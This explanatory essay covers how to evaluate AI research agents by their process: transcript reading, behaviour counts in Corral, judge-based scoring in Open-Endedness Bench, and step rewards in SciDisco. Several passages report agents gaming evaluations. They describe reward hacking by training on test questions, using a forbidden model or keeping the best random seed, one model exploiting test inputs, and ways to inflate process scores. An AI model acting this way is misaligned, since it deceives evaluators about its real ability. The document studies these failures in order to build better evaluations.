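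To find out why models failed, Wu and colleagues read the transcripts. Failing models often settled on a false hypothesis after a few queries and then chose further queries that could not refute it. One function moves the alphabetically lowest letter of a string forward by one place in the alphabet, the second lowest by two places, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept submitting strings that were already in alphabetical order, and concluded that the first letter moves by one place and the second by two:

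| Input | True output | Output under GPT-4.1's rule |
|---|---|---|
| abc | bdf | bdf |
| cab | fbd | dce |

It finally tried an unsorted string on its 19th query. The result contradicted its rule, but it didn't notice.

A transcript alone can't show that the early mistake caused the failure. One suspicion was that GPT-4.1's notes kept the false belief alive, so Wu and colleagues ran the task again with and without them:

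| Condition | Correct guesses | Success per guess |
|---|---|---|
| Sample data only, one guess | 13 of 200 | 6.5% |
| Own queries, with notes | 4 of 182 | 2.2% |
| Own queries, without notes | 1 of 219 | 0.5% |

Removing the notes didn't help, so they were probably not the main problem. GPT-4.1 guessed best when it hadn't collected any data of its own, which suggests that its badly chosen queries misled it. This is only one old model on one task, but it's a good example of using a transcript to find a possible cause and a further experiment to test it.

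Reading transcripts can also reveal faults in the benchmark. GPT-5.1 solved one task after noticing that many test inputs contained the letters "ab", which was the hidden rule. This counted as a success in the knowledge score, although the model had learned the rule from the test inputs.

In *Openhagen Worlds*, Lorup examined all 35 failed runs of GPT-6.1 Sol on a set of trial levels, most of them harder than the published ones. Thirty-two were long campaigns, where the agent has to rely on its notes. The model used its whole experiment budget in all 32. In 29 of them it left part of its notebook empty, and in the other three it filled the notebook only after the readings it needed had disappeared from view. This suggests a specific remedy, better note-taking, which the failure rate alone would not. A designer should also check the successful runs, because if the model left its notebook partly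 empty in those too, poor note-taking would explain little.

### Counting habits in Corral

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* looks for such habits on a much larger scale. The researchers used a framework called Corral to run three models more than 25,000 times on eight kinds of scientific work. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, none of which is current. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. In others, the agent has to work out something hidden, such as the metal ions in a solution or the layout of a resistor network.

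The counts of behaviour come from a sample of 626 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps of each run with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and judgement, then linked related steps, such as a result to the conclusion it informed. The researchers searched these links for predefined patterns. For example, they counted a result as ignored evidence if it had no link to any later step. In one run, the agent obtained a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, but never used the list and instead guessed structures one by one.

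By this method, agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and left a hypothesis untested in 53%. They revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 26%, and used several independent tests of the same hypothesis in 7%.

The 68% figure sounds worse than it is, because a run counts if the agent leaves even one result unused. An agent therefore looks worse the more it investigates. If it overlooks 5% of its results at random, it will overlook at least one in 23% of runs with five results (1 − 0.95⁵) and in 64% of runs with 20 results (1 − 0.95²⁰).

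The coding may also overstate the problem, because the labelling model had instructions to leave out uncertain links, and each missing link can make a result look ignored. Experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links they reviewed in 25 runs, but they seem to have judged only what the model produced, so this check would not reveal missing links.

A comparison of the three models shows how misleading the counts can be:

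| Share of runs in which the agent... | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignored a result | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| left a hypothesis untested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| tested a hypothesis in several independent ways | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Sonnet solved the most tasks in most areas, but it also ignored results most often. It made more tool calls than the other models, so it had more chances to ignore results. GPT-OSS-120B ignored results less often, but many of its runs probably failed before it had gathered much evidence. It made formatting errors in 41% of its runs, and the behaviour counts use only the agent design it struggled with most, under which it scored zero on several kinds of task.

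The other rows match success better, since the best model also revised its hypotheses most often. But these figures are uncertain too, because elsewhere the paper gives different rates of revision after contrary evidence (4% for Sonnet and 1% for GPT-4o) and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The researchers also modelled what predicts success. "Reasoning ability" accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, and the software around the model accounted for 1.5%. But they measured reasoning ability with separate quizzes, not from the logs, and did not include the behaviour counts in the analysis. With only three models, reasoning ability is also hard to distinguish from general model quality.

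In a further experiment, the researchers began new runs by replaying logged steps from earlier ones. In chemical analysis and in working out molecular structures, replaying the first one or two steps of a successful run gave little or no benefit. Replaying nearly all of one helped a great deal, unsurprisingly, since a nearly complete record contains most of the answer. Replaying most of a failed run did serious harm, with success rates of 12% or less. The agents rarely recovered from a wrong line of reasoning once it was in their context, which agrees with the transcripts from BBQ-Bench.

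### Scoring a record when nobody knows the answer

Counting the share of results an agent used, instead of whether it ever ignored one, is fairer to long runs. *Open-Endedness Bench* scores logs in this way, and it doesn't need a known answer. A language model, the judge, reads the log five steps at a time and copies out the agent's claims and actions as short quotations. A program discards any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the log. The judge then answers closed questions, such as whether a given test bears on a given claim, three times each, and the majority decides. The program assembles the answers and computes most scores as

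score = opportunities taken ÷ opportunities offered

In one run, the agent made 59 checks, 33 of which changed the status of one of its claims. It launched 62 experiments, and in 30 cases it read the result, judged it and did not later withdraw it. Its experiment score is the average of 33/59 and 30/62, or 0.52. The agent also dealt properly with all three of its ideas that the evidence contradicted, but it gets no revision score because the method requires at least five such cases.

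In addition to experiments and revision, the method scores whether the agent's claims rest on evidence and whether it avoided reward hacking, which means manipulating its own evaluation. The score for avoiding reward hacking is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of violations, so a single violation halves it.

The researchers scored 119 existing runs, in which agents trained small language models, designed chips or tried to speed up a training program. For 90 of the runs, independent auditors had already judged whether the agent cheated by training on test questions or using a forbidden model. The method flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the auditors had found cheating.

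It also flagged 13 other runs, at least 12 of which the auditors had cleared. These may not be false alarms, because the method covers more kinds of cheating than the audit did, such as repeating a run with different random seeds and keeping the best result. But the audit can't confirm them, and it provides no evidence about the other three scores.

For those, the main evidence is that repeated scoring gives similar results. The median difference was 0.04 with the same judge and 0.08 with another. The average differences for individual scores are less reassuring:

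| What was compared | Evidence | Experiments | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same run, same judge | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Same run, different judge | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Same agent and task, second run | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Different agents | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Changing the judge affected the evidence score as much as changing the agent did. The comparison isn't exact, because the second judge scored only 12 runs, all from chip design, while the other rows come from model training. Still, a small gap between two agents on this score means very little. The experiments score separates agents better.

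That score has a different problem, because it depends on how much the agent writes down. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.08 for experiments and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.51, but Opus's logs omit its reasoning. The method can't distinguish an agent that reasons without writing it down from one that doesn't reason.

The most useful finding came from comparing the logs with recorded results, which showed that agents often mistook noise for improvement. A final score would not have revealed this. When agents trying to speed up training called an experiment an improvement, it beat their best result so far 16% of the time, and 60% of their follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real. In chip design, 29% of the improvements the agent claimed were real, but so were 31% of the experiments it gave no verdict on, so its verdicts didn't help identify real improvements.

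### Predicting performance on new tasks

Psychologists have studied this question for longer. In a MicroDYN task, a person explores a small simulated system with a few inputs and outputs, draws a diagram of which inputs affect which outputs, and then tries to bring the outputs to given targets. Researchers score the diagram for knowledge and the attempt to reach the targets for outcome, and they take process measures from the log of the person's actions.

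PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, included similar tasks in 2012. In one, students had to work out how three unlabelled controls affected temperature and humidity. Greiff, Wüstenberg and Avvisati (2015), in *Computer-generated log-file analyses as a window into students' minds?*, analysed the logs of 16,219 students from 44 countries and economies. Students who varied one control at a time did better on this task and on PISA's problem-solving test as a whole. Countries where more students used the strategy also had higher average scores.

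The first relationship is nearly guaranteed, because varying each control alone makes the answer to this task almost obvious. The relationship with the whole test is more interesting, since it suggests that the strategy reflects a more general skill. But good students may do well at everything, in which case their scores on the first task would have predicted the rest equally well.

An evaluator of AI agents has the same problem. Suppose that across many agents, a process measure has a correlation of 0.5 with success on new tasks. That sounds useful. But suppose also that the knowledge score on the old tasks has a correlation of 0.8 with success on the new ones, and of 0.6 with the process measure. The correlation that remains after accounting for the knowledge score is

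(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.02 / 0.48 = 0.04

so the process measure adds almost nothing. To show that it adds something, an evaluator would have to compare agents with similar knowledge scores on one set of systems and see whether the ones with better process measures do better on another set.

The studies of AI agents covered here mostly relate process measures to success in the same runs, which is an easier test. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, the number of new ideas an agent first tested in the second half of a run had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the run's result. The researchers chose this measure because it best separated good runs from bad ones, so some of the correlation may be luck. Some may also arise because better models have more ideas and get better results. When the same model attempted the same task twice, the run with more late ideas did better in 11 of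 16 pairs. Chance alone would produce at least 11 about 10% of the time.

A measure that works on one benchmark may also fail on another. The number of controlled experiments clearly separated strong models from weak ones in Causal Discovery Bench. On the harder tier of *Openhagen Worlds*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B ran similar numbers of experiments on most levels (6.3 and 5.8 per run on one level), but Flash succeeded 3.9 times as often. Lorup attributes most of the gap to differences in what the models concluded from comparable evidence, though Flash was also allowed more thinking.

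An agent's working habits seem to carry over between similar tasks. *Open-Endedness Bench* measured six aspects of working style, such as how often an agent states a hypothesis before testing it. GPT-5.5 did so for 43% of its claims and the two Claude models for 2% to 3%. Across the six aspects, the choice of model explained a median of 43% of the variation between runs and the choice of task 7%. Randomly shuffled model names would explain about 16%, so the model has a real effect, but a smaller one than the median suggests. All of these runs involved training the same small language model for different tests, so the habits may not carry over to chemistry or biology. Evaluators also can't tell from an agent's habits how well it will perform.

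### Rewarding steps in training

A reward for the final result gives a model little to learn from when most attempts fail. Step rewards, a form of process supervision, are meant to fix this and to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SciDisco, a system that uses step rewards to train models to analyse scientific data.

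SciDisco has 1,686 tasks, each with a hypothesis, a dataset and a hidden list of analysis steps. The list records which steps must come before others. In one task, the agent has to test whether flu-like illness in one age group helps to predict total cases a week later. The task has ten analysis steps, including loading the data, fitting a model and checking its errors, and the final submission counts as an eleventh. The agent gets 1/11 of the reward for each step that a program accepts. If it completes six steps and then gets stuck, it receives 6/11, whereas a reward based only on the final answer would give it nothing.

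The training method compares eight attempts at the same task turn by turn. Suppose two of the eight complete a new step on turn 4, and each earns a reward of 1/11. The average reward on that turn is 2/8 × 1/11 = 0.023. Those two attempts are 0.068 above the average and the other six are 0.023 below it, so training makes the actions the two took on that turn more likely and the actions the other six took less likely.

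Xu and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B, a small and now old model, and tested several versions on DataSciBench, a separate set of data-science tasks with its own automatic checks:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.4% |
| Imitating 5,620 verified analyses | 46.8% |
| Imitation, then a reward for the run as a whole | 49.5% |
| Imitation, then a reward for each step | 56.3% |

Imitation gave the largest gain on DataSciBench, but the step rewards added 9.5 points and the whole-run reward only 2.7. DataSciBench doesn't use SciDisco's lists of steps, so the model had learned more than how to complete those lists. The researchers give no margin of error for the difference. The benefit was also smaller elsewhere. On DABStep, a set of business-data tasks, the trained model's accuracy rose from 12.4% to 17.8%, while a smaller model built for data analysis reached 38.9%.

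Training on correct answers can also work. The main suite of *Openhagen Worlds* rewards only a correct final answer, on tasks where known shortcuts rarely succeed. Lorup trained a nine-billion-parameter model, mainly on its own successful runs. Its success rate on the kinds of task it had practised rose from 9.0% to 14.8%, partly because it made fewer formatting errors. There was no detectable loss on a general science test.

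In a separate study on simulated laboratory tasks, reinforcement learning raised the same model's success rate on new tasks of one kind from 22.1% to 72.1%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored at most 44.6% under the same token limits. The result comes from a single training run, and the trained model's advantage did not extend to a broader test of laboratory data analysis. On that test, Flash scored 84.9% with up to 24,000 tokens per call, while the trained model scored 60.5% and failed one of the checks Lorup had set in advance.

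The SciDisco and Openhagen studies use different models and tasks, so comparing their gains doesn't show which kind of reward is better. In SciDisco's own comparison, step rewards worked better, at least for data analysis that follows a fairly standard sequence.

### Good work that scores badly

An agent may investigate well in a way the designer did not list. SciDisco gives no credit for a turn that combines several steps, although an experienced analyst might sensibly run all the checks on a model at once. It also gives no credit for repeating a completed step, so an agent that re-examines its data falls behind the other attempts on that turn.

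Ten experts judged whether SciDisco's steps and acceptance rules made scientific sense, but they did not measure how often the program rejects sound work in practice. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that accepted progress is only a proxy for scientific quality.

Even experts can struggle to say which habits are good. Corral's table of productive patterns includes holding a hypothesis fixed while adjusting the tests. The accompanying text lists the same pattern as a reasoning breakdown, because it can protect a hypothesis from refutation. Both descriptions can be right, depending on why the test needed adjusting.

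Designers can reduce the problem by giving credit for what the agent established, regardless of how it did so. In the heated-plate tasks, GPT-6 Astra's ranges usually contained the true value even when it had not named the missing physics. The knowledge score did not penalize this good work, but a checklist that required the name would have.

If a near-ideal reference solver scores low on a process measure, the measure penalizes good work. The share of controlled experiments fails this check in the contamination puzzle, where the best strategy is to test many samples together.

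### Steps without substance

Conversely, an agent can perform every step without using the results. In SciDisco's flu task, the agent fitted a model, ran the required check on the model's errors and found a week-to-week correlation of 0.96, a clear sign that the model had missed something. The program accepted the step, and the agent moved on to the next one. None of the remaining steps required it to improve the model. Its conclusion may still be right, since three alternative methods agreed with it, but the agent received credit for running the check without having to respond to the result.

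Training on step rewards could make agents more likely to run a check and ignore its result, because that is the easiest way to earn the reward. A written procedure, such as the five-step one in Causal Discovery Bench, could have a similar effect.

*Open-Endedness Bench* tries to prevent empty steps by crediting an agent's statements only when its actions back them up. A check counts if its result changes the status of a claim, and admitting that an idea failed counts only if the agent also repairs the idea or explains why it failed. The researchers list five ways to game the scores, such as stating many trivial hypotheses or presenting an old result as a new insight. They describe a defence against each but haven't yet tested these defences on an agent trying to get a high score. The method also needs a median of 652 calls to the judge per run, which makes it too expensive to use as a training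 reward.

Designers can test for this weakness with another scripted agent that carries out every listed step in order and then submits a random answer. If it gets a high process score, the measure mostly rewards performing the steps, whether or not the agent uses the results. Even if a measure passes this test, a score computed from a single run can't prove that the answer depended on the evidence.

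### A good investigation with a wrong answer

In three of the 35 failed runs that Lorup examined, GPT-6.1 Sol's evidence left two explanations equally likely, and the model picked the wrong one. A right-or-wrong score treats these runs like any other failure. A process measure could show that the agent had come close, and so could a knowledge score if the agent were allowed to answer with probabilities.

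In other cases the procedure itself is flawed. Suppose an agent tests ten variables that have no effect, each in a properly controlled experiment at the 5% significance level. The chance that at least one appears to have an effect is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A typical checklist doesn't include a correction for running many tests, so the agent can follow every rule on it and still report a false cause. A designer who finds runs with high process scores and wrong answers should check whether the checklist is missing a step before blaming bad luck.

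### Counting a process measure or only reporting it

When the evaluator has the ground truth, a process measure should normally help explain the knowledge score, not count toward it. Suppose agent A has a knowledge score of 0.9 and a process score of 0.5, and agent B has the reverse. Both average 0.7, but someone who needs accurate predictions should choose A. Reporting the two scores separately preserves this difference and shows readers that A's methods deserve a closer look.

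A process measure should count when the task requires certain conduct, such as keeping test questions out of the training data, staying within safety limits or not opening restricted files. A violation matters even if the answer is right, and may make the result meaningless. The designer should state these rules in advance and have a person review the evidence before disqualifying a run, since automatic flags can be wrong.

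Process measures can also be used in training if the trained model improves its score on a separate measure of knowledge, tested on systems it hasn't seen. A rising process score isn't enough, because the model may only be learning to perform the steps.

When there is no ground truth, as in most real research, process measures may be among the few things an evaluator can score. They can support the claim that an agent tested its ideas and responded to the results, but not that its conclusions are true. Before ranking agents on these measures, the evaluator should have a second judge score the same runs and ignore any difference between agents' scores that is no larger than the difference between the judges' scores.
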